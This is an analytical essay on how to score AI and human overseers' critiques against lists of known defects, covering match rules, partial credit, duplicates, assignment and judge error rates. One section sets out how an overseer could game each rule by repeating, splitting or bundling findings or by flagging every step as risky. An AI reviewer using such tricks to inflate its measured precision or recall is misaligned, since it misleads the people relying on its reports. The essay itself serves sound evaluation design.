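NIST has faced these cases for years with static analysis tools, which search code for bugs without running it. In 2009, two of its categories for relating warnings to known flaws were loose. A "coincidental" warning reported a lower-level weakness that might lead a user to the listed one, and an "other weakness instance" was the same type of weakness elsewhere in the code. In 2010, the analysts found no coincidental warnings, and they stopped looking for other instances because they wanted to know whether tools had found the particular vulnerability. They still accepted warnings that described the same instance from a different perspective or reached it by a different path.

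For SATE VI, which ran from 2018 to 2023, Delaitre and colleagues wrote down a trace for each bug, meaning the sequence of steps that leads to it. The analysts first looked for warnings at any key step of the trace, then judged whether those warnings described the weakness properly. They sorted the results into five categories:

- miss: the tool reported nothing relevant
- hint: a warning could indirectly lead a reviewer to the bug
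- partial: a related warning appeared at one of the key steps
- alternate: the tool reported the same bug on a different branch of the code
- match: the tool reported the full trace

Full, partial and alternate matches counted as true positives, but hints did not. The results for Wireshark, which had 75 known bugs, show how much depends on what counts as a match. The table lists four of the 11 tools under the aliases NIST gave them. Its last column counts the true positives for which the tool stopped giving the warning once the bug was fixed.

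| Tool | Full matches | True positives (with partial and alternate) | True positives plus hints | True positives absent from fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 11 | 17 | 20 | 15 |
| D | 8 | 13 | 25 | 7 |
| F | 1 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| H | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

Even for the same warnings on the same code, the tools' ranking depends on what counts as a match. Tool C leads on full matches and on true positives, but if hints count, tool D finds five more bugs than C. Tool F falls from 12 bugs to 1 when only full matches count, while tool H falls from 12 to 9.

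Judging by the last column, the amount of detail in a warning is an imperfect guide to whether the tool detected the bug. Most of F's warnings were partial reports, but it repeated none of them on the fixed code. D repeated 6 of its 13 warnings there. Only 5 of the 13 were partial reports, so at least one of the repeated warnings was a full match that described the complete path to the bug.

The same test works on critiques. Suppose someone repairs R2 by reducing the visits table to one row per patient. B's complaint about patients without visits would apply equally to the repaired script, which is good evidence that B's overseer had not seen the duplication. A human overseer who has seen the flawed version would remember it, so a different person would need to review the repaired one.

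But the repaired version has to closely resemble the flawed one. In Sakai, a learning management system, NIST planted bugs that let attackers insert commands into database queries. The flawed code used an unsafe method with unfiltered input, and the fixed code used a different method that is safe by design. A tool could tell the versions apart by the method used, without analysing how the input should be filtered. Delaitre and colleagues think this may explain why the tools did so well on Sakai, and they recommend that the fixed version keep the unsafe method and filter its input.

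### Criteria in tests of AI reviewers

McAleese and colleagues left most of the decision to the rater. For their measure, critique-bug inclusion, the rater reads a description of the known bug and judges whether the critique pointed out "the particular problem described just above". The scale runs from 1 ("definitely missed") through 4 ("I'm unsure") to 7 ("definitely included"). It therefore records how sure the rater is, and a 4 does not mean that the critique got half of the bug right.

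The form sensibly has separate questions about invented problems and nitpicks (findings that are true but too trivial to report), so a critique can get a 7 for including the bug and still lose marks for a false claim next to it. But raters can't tell from the question alone which parts of the report must agree, although the contractors had further instructions about where the boundaries between ratings lay. For B's finding on R2, one rater might choose 2 because the cause is wrong, and another might choose 5 because the critique does identify the merge as a problem.

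Calculating recall from such ratings also requires a cutoff. If B's critique got 7, 4, 1, 7 and 7 for the five defects, its recall would be 0.80 with a cutoff of 4 and 0.60 with one of 5. McAleese and colleagues partly avoid depending on a cutoff by comparing ratings. Each contractor saw four critiques of the same code together, without knowing who or what had written them, and the team counted how often one critique got a higher rating than another.

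Pereira and colleagues have a judge model apply a written criterion to each comment. A comment is a hit if it accurately identifies the known bug or "directly relate[s] to" it. The second condition is much looser than the first. B's finding misidentifies the problem in R2 but arguably relates to it, because both concern the same merge. The judge receives a description of the bug and the names of the files that the patch changed, but not the patch, so it would have difficulty applying a same-change rule.

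They also tried a strict and a lenient version of the judge's instructions on reviews by GPT-5.2. The strict version lists several grounds for a hit, including the same logical flaw and the same incorrect behaviour. Incorrect behaviour is a consequence of a flaw, so a finding that reports only a symptom could count as a hit even under the strict version. The table shows the share of the 174 known defects that the judges counted as found in GPT-5.2's first review attempt.

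| Judge | Standard wording | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.3% | 21.8% | 26.4% |

With GPT-5.4 as judge, the lenient wording produced the lowest recall of the three. One possible reason is that, under this wording, the judge must identify the issue a comment describes before deciding whether it matches. That extra step may exclude more loosely related comments than the word "generous", which also appears in the instructions, lets in. A label such as "strict" evidently describes a criterion poorly, so evaluators should publish the full wording.

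The comparison between protocols was more consistent than the absolute scores. When GPT-5.2 criticised and revised its own review, the share of defects found rose by 2.9 to 8.7 percentage points under all nine combinations of judge and wording.

### Who acts on the finding

Whether B's overseer succeeded depends on how the critique will be used. If a person will check each finding, there is a case for giving credit for identifying the right passage, because the person then has one line to inspect instead of a whole script. They might run the merge and see 260 rows.

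But a wrong reason can also lead the reader away from the defect. A reader checking B's finding would naturally look for patients who disappeared in the merge. There are none, so the reader may dismiss the complaint and trust the merge more than before. In this respect, "the join looks risky" could be the more useful finding, because it leaves the question open.

How contractors used CriticGPT gives some reason to doubt that readers will correct a faulty explanation. When they started from its critique, they commonly kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often edited the wording. McAleese and colleagues don't report what happened to comments that identified the right place but the wrong cause. If contractors treated those comments like the rest, they would usually either leave the error in or delete the whole comment, including the correct location.

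For critiques that a person will check, a narrower version of the repair rule is reasonable. A finding matches if testing its claim and, if the claim is true, tracing it to its source would lead a competent reader to repair the listed defect. B's finding fails because its claim is false, so the reader would stop there. "The join looks risky" fails because it makes no definite claim to test. The finding about 260 patients passes, as do the hedged guess and the unexplained repair. Tracing the duplicate patients in the side-effects table would lead to a repair somewhere else, so that finding does not match R2.

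This criterion has drawbacks. The matcher has to predict what a reader would do, which is harder to agree on than whether two line numbers are the same. The criterion also needs a limit on the reader's effort, perhaps half an hour. Otherwise, a distant symptom could match any flaw that contributed to it. Some scorers will also prefer to give B's finding fractional credit.

If nobody will check the findings, for example because a program edits the script automatically, the overseer's finding should match only if it states a change that removes the defect or gives the cause precisely enough to determine one. B's left join would leave the duplicates in place. The finding about 260 patients is valuable to a human reader but risky here, because a program could respond by changing the number in the results table to 200, which would hide the defect and leave the analysis wrong.

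A wrong reason matters least when the only decision is whether to reject the whole output, though the score should then include results on repaired versions. If the critiques will be used to train a critic model, a same-place rule is a poor choice even if it ranks current overseers correctly, because it would reward the model for flagging suspicious-looking lines whether or not it correctly identified what was wrong with them.

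## Partial matches, duplicates and findings that cover several defects

Protocol B's finding on R2 identifies the right merge but the wrong problem, so a matcher may well call it a partial match. Strict scoring gives a partial match no credit, lenient scoring gives it full credit, and fractional scoring gives it partial credit, usually half.

| Credit for B's finding on R2 | Precision of B | Recall of B | F1 of B |
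|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 0 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Half: 0.5 | 3.5/10 = 0.35 | 3.5/5 = 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Lenient: 1 | 4/10 = 0.40 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.53 |

B's F1 stays below A's 0.67 under every rule, but its recall exceeds A's 0.60 if the partial match receives any credit.

An evaluator can check whether the credit given to partial matches matters by scoring the protocols with a credit of 0 (strict) and again with a credit of 1 (lenient). Recall and precision both change linearly with the credit, so a protocol that leads on either measure at both extremes also leads on it at every fraction in between. The evaluator only has to defend a particular fraction when different protocols lead at the two extremes.

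### What half credit means

In their comparison of code-review models, Kumar and colleagues count a partial match as half a true positive. The half could represent uncertainty about whether a finding matches. If the matcher assigns a 50% chance that a finding describes R2, the expected number of matches is 0.5. This works only if about half of such findings actually match, which an evaluator can check by inspecting a sample more closely.

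B's case is different because it is clear what the overseer meant. The finding identifies the right place but the wrong cause, and 0.5 is a judgement about how much credit that deserves. Suppose one overseer explains R1 fully and misses R2, while another points to the faulty lines for both defects and explains neither. Each has a recall of 0.5 on these two defects. The first critique should lead to one repair, while the second might lead to two if a statistician investigates both lines, or none if a program only applies the overseer's suggestions.

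A partial match deserves half credit only if it leads to a repair about half as often as a full match does. An evaluator could measure both repair rates. If readers repaired the defect after 80% of full matches and 20% of partial ones, a partial match should get 0.25 credit. An easier safeguard is to publish the counts (B found three defects fully, found one partly and missed one) so that others can apply their own credit.

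Partial matches to the same defect can also add up. "The join looks risky" gives the location of R2, and "the results cover 260 patients, but the trial enrolled 200" gives its consequence. Neither states the cause, but an overseer who writes both has come close to identifying the defect. Adding the two credits seems fairer here than taking the higher one, but only because the remarks supply different parts of the defect. A second remark that the join looks risky should add nothing.

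### Repeated findings

Suppose a critique reports R2 three times in different words and makes one false claim. Its recall is 1/5 in any case, but its precision depends on how the evaluator treats the repeats:

- 3/4 if every repeat counts as a hit
- 1/4 if the first report counts as a hit and the repeats count as errors
- 1/2 if the evaluator merges the three reports into one finding

Merging best describes the overseer's contribution, which is one true claim and one false one. Counting repeats as errors treats true statements as false, although repeats do waste a reader's time. Kumar's *SWE-PRBench* handles repetition and error separately. Only one model comment can get credit for matching each human comment. A leftover comment that isn't fabricated is labeled "plausible", which does not count as a hallucination, and the overall score includes a separate penalty for redundancy.

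Evaluators should merge repeated false claims too. If they merge only the findings that match, a critique that makes one true claim once and one false claim three times has a precision of 1/4, while the critique above has 1/2, even though both contain one distinct true claim and one distinct false one. Merging false claims takes extra work because they don't match any list entry, so the matcher has to compare them with each other.

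Duplicates are unavoidable when a protocol combines several overseers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, scored AI reviews of 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each. One review by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the material, matched 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 matched 64. Both matched 35 of the same errors, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, a recall of 57%. Counting the duplicates twice would have given 120, or 80%. Treating the 35 repeats as false positives would lower the pair's precision because the models agreed, although agreement between two different models is, if anything, a reason to take a finding more seriously.

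### One comment, two defects

An overseer may also describe two defects in one comment, such as "the script drops rows with missing outcomes, and the merge then duplicates patients". Suppose the critique contains one false claim and this comment, which covers R1 and R2.

Precision and recall need separate numerators here. If the evaluator counts defects for both, there are two true positives, and precision is 2/2 despite the false claim. If the evaluator counts comments for both, there is one, and recall is 1/5 although the overseer found two defects. With separate numerators, precision is 1/2 because one of the two comments matches the list, and recall is 2/5 because the critique covers two of the five entries.

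The evaluator could instead split the comment into its two claims before scoring. Precision would then be 2/3 and would no longer depend on whether the overseer wrote one long comment or two short ones.

### Pairing as an assignment problem

Many evaluators avoid these complications with one-to-one matching, in which each finding can match at most one defect and each defect at most one finding. But when a finding fits several defects, someone has to choose which one to match it to.

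Mathematically, this is an assignment problem. Give every allowed pair of a finding *i* and a defect *j* a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, such as 1 for a full match and 0.5 for a partial one. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the evaluator pairs them and 0 otherwise. The best assignment is the choice of *x* that makes

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

as large as possible while using each finding and each defect at most once. That total is then the numerator of both precision and recall.

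A common shortcut is to go through the findings in the order listed and credit each with the first unmatched defect it fits. Suppose finding 1, "the number of patients is wrong after the cleaning and merging steps", fits R1 or R2, and finding 2, "rows with missing outcomes disappear", fits only R1.

| Method | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Defects credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed order | R1 | none left | 1 |
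| Best assignment | R2 | R1 | 2 |

If the overseer had written the findings in the opposite order, the shortcut would have credited both. Taking the strongest pair first makes the order irrelevant but doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose finding 1 has a weight of 0.9 with R1 and 0.8 with R2, while finding 2 matches only R1, with a weight of 0.8. The strongest-first method pairs finding 1 with R1 and leaves finding 2 unmatched, for a total of 0.9, while the best assignment totals 1.6. Each pair the method takes can block at most two pairs from the best assignment, neither with a higher weight than the pair taken, so the method always reaches at least half of the best total.

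Both shortcuts are in use. Kumar matches the strongest pairs first, then tries to match leftover comments to the remaining human comments without undoing any earlier pair. Song assigns each finding to its highest-scoring error and credits each error once, in listed order. As Song describes the rule, a finding whose best error is already taken does not move to its next-highest-scoring error. If finding 1 scores higher on R1 than on R2, this rule credits only one defect whichever finding comes first.

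The choice between greedy and best assignment may have little practical effect. *EPPC-CARE* (2026), a study of labelling messages between patients and their care providers, compares two labelling methods under both a greedy assignment and one that makes as many pairs as possible. Each method's average F1 score was the same under both assignments to two decimal places, at 60.41 and 63.27. Requiring the marked passages to be identical cut the scores to 35.81 and 37.64, so the match criterion mattered far more than the assignment method. Vague findings that fit several entries would probably widen the gap between greedy and best assignment. With five defects and ten findings, a computer finds the best assignment almost instantly, so there is little reason to accept even a small error.

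One-to-one matching is unfair when the list divides flaws more finely than a competent reader would. Suppose the list has separate entries for the duplicated rows, the inflated patient count and a wrong average age, all caused by the same merge. An overseer who explained the merge would get credit for only one of the three. A finding should be allowed to match several entries if fixing what it describes would remove them all. Combining those entries before scoring would be better still.

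Some rules fall between one-to-one and unrestricted matching. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, includes a measure that gives each item full credit in a one-to-one match and 0.8 credit in a match involving several items. This measure would add 1.6 to the numerator of recall for the comment about R1 and R2, compared with 1 under one-to-one matching and 2 under unrestricted matching.

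### Partial credit for translation errors

Researchers in machine translation have tested such rules on much larger sets of errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme for annotating translations, people mark the span of text that contains each error and record its type and severity. Programs that detect errors also mark spans, so partial credit can depend on how much two annotations overlap.

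*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) illustrates the rules with the phrase "The quick brown fox jumps". Suppose the reference list has three errors, "The", "quick" and "fox", and a program marks two spans, "The quick" and "fox".

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, identical boundaries | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| One-to-one, full credit for any overlap | 2/2 | 2/3 |
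| One-to-one, partial credit for overlap | 7/9 | 2/3 |
| Shared characters, without pairing | 11/12 | 3/3 |

In the third row, "The quick" pairs with "quick". The five characters they share are 5/9 of the program's entry and all of the reference entry, so the pair adds 5/9 to the numerator of precision and 1 to that of recall. "Fox" adds 1 to each, and "The" remains unfound. Critiques could be scored in a similar way. A comment that lists five possible causes of R2, including the true one, covers the whole defect, but only a fifth of the comment is right.

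The last row shows the method used in the 2025 evaluation at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. It counts characters, so a long error gets more weight than a short one, even though MQM records severity separately from length.

Perrella and colleagues ranked 13 error detectors on the 2025 data by F1 under all four rules. The table has four of them.

| Detector | Identical boundaries | Full credit | Partial credit | Shared characters |
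|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AIP.sec | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |

AIP.sec ranks first under one rule and second to last under another. Its precision under the partial-credit rule is 37%, the highest of the 13 detectors, but its recall is only 12%. Some of the other changes in rank are less meaningful than they seem, because the detectors ranked fifth to ninth under partial credit are within one point of F1. Across all 13, the rank correlation is 0.94 between full and partial credit, but 0.68 between identical boundaries and partial credit. For ranking the detectors as they stand, whether inexact boundaries were accepted at all made more difference than how much credit they earned.

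The amount of credit given for a partial match matters more once detectors can adapt to it. Perrella and colleagues extended both ends of every span that four language models had marked. This made the marks less precise, but F1 still rose under the full-credit rule, while it fell under partial credit. The rule requiring identical boundaries was too strict, since a few extra characters brought F1 close to zero. They recommend partial credit with one-to-one matching, pooled over all translations. WMT (2026) adopted this as the main measure for its next evaluation and planned to use the best assignment, with greedy matching as a fallback.

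*Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) reports the same effect in a working system for finding errors in Arabic dialect translations. Widening the boundaries of its marks improved its score by 0.0090 under the competition's rule but by only 0.0019 under the partial-credit rule, so most of the apparent gain came from covering more characters.

Partial credit does not settle every disagreement. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in the same English–Russian translations. Two marks counted as a full match if they shared even one character, yet one linguist's marks had a precision of only 44% and a recall of 47% when scored against those of the other two. More than half of the marks had no counterpart even under this lenient rule, so most of the disagreement was about more than where an error begins and ends.

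Translation researchers also give half credit for marking an error in the right place with the wrong severity. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) gives half a point when two annotators mark the same character but disagree about the error's severity, and *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) describes the same rule in the 2025 WMT evaluation. For 2026, WMT also weighted each error by its severity, 1 for major and 0.25 for minor, so missing one major error lowers recall as much as missing four minor ones.

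### How an overseer could exploit each rule

If repeats count as hits, an overseer can report the most certain defect nine times, add one guess and have a precision of at least 90%. A less obvious way to inflate precision is to split one defect into several findings, for example by reporting the place, cause, consequence and remedy of R2 separately. With two false claims alongside, precision would be 4/6, compared with 1/3 if R2 were reported once. Merging prevents this only if the matcher recognises that the four findings describe one defect.

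Bundling findings into one comment raises an overseer's score when the evaluator counts comments and lets each match any number of defects. If B's overseer put all ten findings into one comment, B's precision would rise from 0.40 to 1.0 under lenient scoring, because that comment matches at least one defect. Recall would stay at 0.80, and F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.89, compared with A's 0.67. One-to-one matching would prevent this by cutting recall to 1/5, but it would also lower the scores of overseers who write long comments without meaning to exploit the scoring. Splitting every comment into its separate claims removes the advantage without this side effect.

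Broad comments exploit lenient and fractional credit. Suppose the trial analysis has 20 steps, five of them with one defect each, and an overseer writes "this step looks risky" about every step. If a correct place counts as a partial match, the scores are:

| Credit for a partial match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half: 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lenient: 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

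With lenient credit, this overseer has perfect recall without having understood anything, and even half credit gives a recall not far below A's 0.60.

In translation, the equivalent of a broad comment is a span that marks too much text. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which a human's span of 60 characters and a candidate span of 40 share 34 characters. The spans match because 34 is 85% of the shorter one, above the 80% threshold. But under that rule, a single span over the whole translation would match every listed error. *HiMATE* (2025) prevents this by requiring the overlap to be a large enough share of both spans. With the same 80% threshold, the spans in the example would not match, since 34 is only 57% of 60.

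Counting shared characters without pairing errors creates the opposite problem, because a program can split one error into many without lowering its score. Perrella and colleagues point out that in the fox example, a program could mark each of the 11 wrong characters as a separate error and get a perfect F1, although there are only three errors.

Even the best assignment can match duplicates of one finding to different defects. If an overseer writes "the number of patients is wrong" twice, that vague finding fits both R1 and R2, so the assignment pairs one copy with each. Evaluators should therefore merge duplicates before they pair findings with defects.

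The experiment with lengthened spans suggests a way to test a scoring rule before relying on it. An evaluator could alter a few real critiques by repeating every finding, joining all the findings into one comment, or replacing each finding with a remark that the step looks risky, and then score the altered versions. None of these changes adds information about the defects, so if the score rises, the rule is counting findings incorrectly.

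## How people, text rules and models decide matches, and how often they err

Somebody still has to apply the match criterion to each finding. One person could check the invented trial's 14 findings against its five listed defects in about an hour. Real tests are much larger. In the benchmark by Pereira and colleagues, one of the nine review systems wrote about 1,600 comments. Evaluators therefore usually have people label a sample and leave the rest to a text rule, a model or both.

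### People

Evaluators judge automatic matchers by how well they agree with people, but people also disagree with each other about matches. Usability researchers ran into this when comparing ways of finding faults in software interfaces, because they had to decide whether two evaluators had described the same problem. In *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008) had 52 novice evaluators match the same set of descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One technique grouped problems with similar solutions, much like a same-change rule. Another had evaluators set priorities for the application's owner, and the other two used published schemes for analysing usability problems. The number of groups and the problems in them differed between techniques. Hornbæk and Frøkjær warned that matching "may be fundamentally unreliable".

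In a related experiment, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices match problems alone and then in teams, while 10 experts matched the same problems independently. Individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær proposed treating matching as a way to make sense of the problems, without assuming that a correct matching exists.

Working in teams seemed to improve agreement in that experiment, but agreement reached through discussion can be misleading. In *Problems of consolidating usability problems* (2008), ten novices merged problems more readily when they worked together than when they worked alone, apparently because they were easily persuaded. Two people who match critiques should therefore record their decisions separately before discussing them.

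OpenAI's raters agreed more often when they had a known bug to look for, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports a similar pattern among model judges. The judges' decisions on whether a review had detected a planted error correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When a similar panel judged flaws without a record of a planted error to check against, the correlation was only 0.32 to 0.58.

### Text rules

Xi and colleagues asked overseers to quote the passages that contain an error, so that a program could compare the quotations with the passages on the reference list. It measures how alike two passages are by counting word edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one word:

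similarity = 1 − word edits ÷ words in the longer passage

A similarity above 0.5 counts as a match. "Algorithm A is better than B" and "algorithm B is better than A" differ in two of their six words, so their similarity is 0.67 and they match despite their opposite meanings. This does little harm when the goal is only to identify which passage the overseer pointed to.

Because a quotation may be longer or shorter than the listed passage, the program also compares each one in full with every run of consecutive sentences in the other, and keeps the highest similarity. Quotations have a length limit so that overseers can't quote whole pages.

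As a second way to find a match, a model judge compares the quotations with the listed passages and decides whether any quotation comes from the same place as a listed passage. An error counts as found if either method finds a match.

The paper on colluding reviewers, in which Gemini had weakened the formula for bids, shows why two ways of matching can help. The sixth of seven quotations from the model Grok 4 was the altered sentence. Its similarity to the listed version was only 0.62, apparently because the list gave the formula in typesetting code, while Grok had copied it from the PDF. The judge rejected the quotation, although its instructions covered this difference in format. The text rule accepted it, so Grok got credit. A sentence with a longer formula could have failed both tests.

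Both routes match by location, without using the overseer's explanation. For this error, the list included the altered sentence and five other passages that the change had made incorrect, among them the headline claim that colluders secure up to 30% of their target papers. An overseer who quoted that claim for an unrelated reason would have gotten credit for finding the error.

Text rules work much worse when overseers describe a flaw in their own words. Suppose the entry for R2 reads "the merge duplicates patients with several visits". B's mistaken finding, "the merge loses patients with no visits", has a similarity of 0.71 to the entry. The correct finding, "each repeat visit adds an extra row", has a similarity of 0 because it shares no words with it.

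A text rule can reward quotation even when a critique does not identify the error. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares model reviewers who had the material needed to check an answer with reviewers who did not. On one dataset, the uninformed reviewers scored 95% and the informed ones 92% under a rule that rewarded overlap with quoted text. The uninformed reviewers quoted heavily, and the rule did not require their complaints to identify the error.

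### A text rule followed by a model

Kumar and colleagues used a program for the clear cases and a model for the rest. The program counts a finding as a match if it names the right file, is within five lines of the listed defect, and has a compatible type, so that "bug" can match "logic". It counts a finding in a file with no listed defect as a false positive. If the file is right but the line or type is not, Claude Opus 4.6 decides whether the finding is a match, a partial match or a false positive. The program settles about 70% of cases without the cost of a model call.

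Suppose the faulty merge in the invented trial is on line 40 of the script, and the list gives its type as "bug".

| Finding, reported as a bug | Place | Result of the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| "The merge loses patients without visits" | script, line 40 | match |
| "The averages count some patients twice" | script, line 95 | sent to the model |
| "The results cover 260 patients, but the trial enrolled 200" | results table | false positive |

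B's finding is counted as a full match before its explanation is checked. The correct finding about 260 patients is not matched because it points to the place where the consequence appears. The model could have corrected both decisions, but it is given only the middle case.

The five-line tolerance also rules out few wrong findings in very short changes. Half of the planted changes in this benchmark were five lines or shorter, so almost any finding about the changed code would pass the location test. The first pass then had to rely mostly on comment type to separate right findings from wrong ones. It may therefore have accepted wrong findings more often on the planted bugs than on the real pull requests, which were much longer.

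### Model judges

A model judge can also make every decision itself, reading one entry and one comment at a time and answering whether the comment identifies that defect. For R2, a competent judge should accept "each repeat visit adds an extra row" and reject the complaint about lost patients.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, tested this approach before using it in MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 code-review tasks. Four senior developers examined a random 10% of the model-written comments and recorded how many of the listed defects the comments identified. The team then compared these hit rates with several automatic measures using weighted kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalises large differences more than small ones.

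| Automatic measure | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 (shared runs of up to four words) | 0.27 |
| A model's score for the quality of the comment | 0.55–0.60 |
| A model's yes-or-no decision on each defect | 0.67–0.73 |

The ranges cover three judge models. Each agreed more closely with the developers when deciding on a specific defect than when scoring quality. A comment can be clear, relevant and useful without mentioning the listed defect.

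In an early pilot by Xi and colleagues, the text rule agreed with people better than the model did, the opposite of the result in MCR-Bench. The overseers in the pilot quoted passages, while the reviewers in MCR-Bench described defects. MCR-Bench also used newer judges.

The kappa of 0.73 for the best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, does not distinguish missed matches from false ones. A judge that rejects too many correct matches and one that accepts too many false ones could have the same kappa, but the first would lower measured recall and the second would raise it.

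### Checks against human labels

The following checks do separate the two kinds of error. Each case is one critique and one known flaw.

| Matcher | Cases | Real matches recognised | Non-matches wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, pilot | 190 | 38 of 42 (90%) | 18 of 148 (12%) |
| Xi and colleagues, main check | 253 | 62 of 63 (98%) | 6 of 190 (3%) |
| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | 100 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 0 of 56 |

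In the pilot, the text rule alone recognised 33 of the 42 real matches and wrongly accepted 15 non-matches. Adding the model judge found five more real matches but also accepted three more false ones. These counts follow from the published precision and recall. Adding the judge is reasonable if the aim is to miss few matches, but about a third of the accepted matches in the pilot were false.

For the main check, two of three graduate-level machine-learning researchers labeled each of 285 cases from 29 papers. They disagreed on 32, or 11%. Xi and colleagues tested the matcher on the remaining 253, where it made six false matches and missed one real match. Its agreement with the researchers was 0.93 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, while the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.73. The 0.93 leaves out the cases that were hard enough for the researchers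 to disagree on, so the matcher was not necessarily more reliable than they were. If it had been wrong on half of those 32 cases, its error rate would have risen from 3% on the 253 cases to 8% on all 285.

Removing the disputed cases probably also explains part of the improvement on the pilot. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) similarly warns that tests that pool several people's labels often make model judges appear to match or surpass people when those people disagree.

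Of the 285 cases, 11% were disputed and only 63 were agreed matches. Recall is therefore 22% if none of the disputed cases counts as found and 33% if all of them do. Readers would learn more from seeing both figures than from the alpha.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a Claude judge decided whether reviews had identified a specific flaw in a claim. One researcher labeled 100 reviews, and the judge disagreed on five, each time denying credit that the researcher gave. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reported a similar result for security flaws. Two PhD students labeled 50 findings without seeing the judge's decisions and agreed with each other on all of them. The judge differed from them on two, wrongly rejecting both. A check of every match the judge accepted in the full evaluation found one false match.

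In a study by Pereira and colleagues, two software engineers and a technical director each labeled 60 comments as a match to the known bug, a valid suggestion about something else, or noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the majority's label for 71.7% of the comments. The experts agreed with each other 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the pair.

The 71.7% slightly overstates how well the judge matches the experts, because agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person. The detailed results imply that the judge agreed with an individual expert 57% of the time on average, which is still within the range of agreement among the experts themselves. But for 17 of the 60 comments, it chose a label that none of the three experts had chosen.

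Pereira and colleagues also tested whether the judge could replace one of the experts. They set each expert aside in turn and checked whether the judge agreed with the other two as well as that expert did, after an allowance for the cost of human labeling. The judge beat none of the three experts with an allowance of 0.2 or less, and two of them with an allowance of 0.3. Whether replacing an expert with the judge is justified therefore depends on how much one is willing to pay for experts.

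Some of these disagreements are over whether a comment is a valid suggestion or noise, and they don't affect recall because neither label counts as finding the listed bug. Most of the judge's remaining errors lowered recall because it labeled real hits as valid suggestions.

The choice of judge also mattered for reviewers other than GPT-5.2. For example, the measured recall of GPT-5-mini with self-revision was 28% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, 36% with DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge and 37% with GPT-5.4. Self-revision raised recall for all four models tested under every judge, but the ranking of the models sometimes differed between judges. When both models revised their reviews, GPT-5.2 had higher recall than GPT-5-mini under Claude but lower recall under the other two judges. Similarly, Kumar reports a kappa of 0.75 in validating the judge for *SWE-PRBench*, but 0.616 in a cross-check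 with a second judge.

### What matching errors do to recall

Let *r* be the share of listed defects that an overseer really found. The matcher recognises a found defect with probability *s* and wrongly credits a missed one with probability *f*. On average, the observed recall is

observed recall = *s*·*r* + *f*·(1 − *r*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*r*

If *s* and *f* are the same for two overseers, their observed recalls differ by the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. With the pilot's rates of 0.90 and 0.12, true recalls of 0.60 and 0.80 would appear as 0.59 and 0.74. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 16. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence would take roughly 1.6 times as many outputs.

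But *f* is unlikely to be the same for critiques of different lengths. Every extra finding gives the matcher another chance to credit a defect by mistake. If each finding has a probability *p* of a false match to a given missed defect, and these mistakes are independent, then for a critique with *n* findings

*f* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, *f* is about 8% for the four findings in A's critique and 18% for the ten in B's. If both overseers really find half of the defects and *s* is 0.95 for both, A's observed recall would be 51% and B's 57%. If both find only a fifth, the figures would be 25% and 34%. The longer critique gains more when recall is low because more missed defects can be credited by mistake.

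A false-match rate of 2% per quotation is plausible. Overseers in the main test by Xi and colleagues returned about six quotations per paper on average. If those in the pilot did the same, the pilot's false-match rate of 12% per paper comes to about 2% per quotation. The main check's rate of 3% per paper comes to about 0.5%.

As overseers in that test, GPT-5 returned between eight and nine quotations per paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned about four. The extra quotations would explain only about one point of GPT-5's 19-point lead in recall at 0.5% per quotation, and about four points at 2%.

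False matches also raise precision, and the effect grows with the length of the reference list. If each comparison has a 2% chance of a false match, a finding that matches none of five defects still has a nearly 10% chance of being counted as a match. One-to-one matching prevents a vague finding from being matched to more than one defect, but it does not remove the advantage of writing more findings.

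### Correcting for the errors

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can turn the formula around:

true recall = (observed recall − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the rates from the main check apply to all overseers, GPT-5's recall on the FLAWS errors falls from 39% to 38%, and Gemini's falls from 20% to 17%. With the pilot's rates, the corrected recalls are 34% and 10%. The correction is larger for the weaker overseer because false credits make up more of its score. It is probably too large for Gemini, because Gemini's shorter lists should have a lower *f*.

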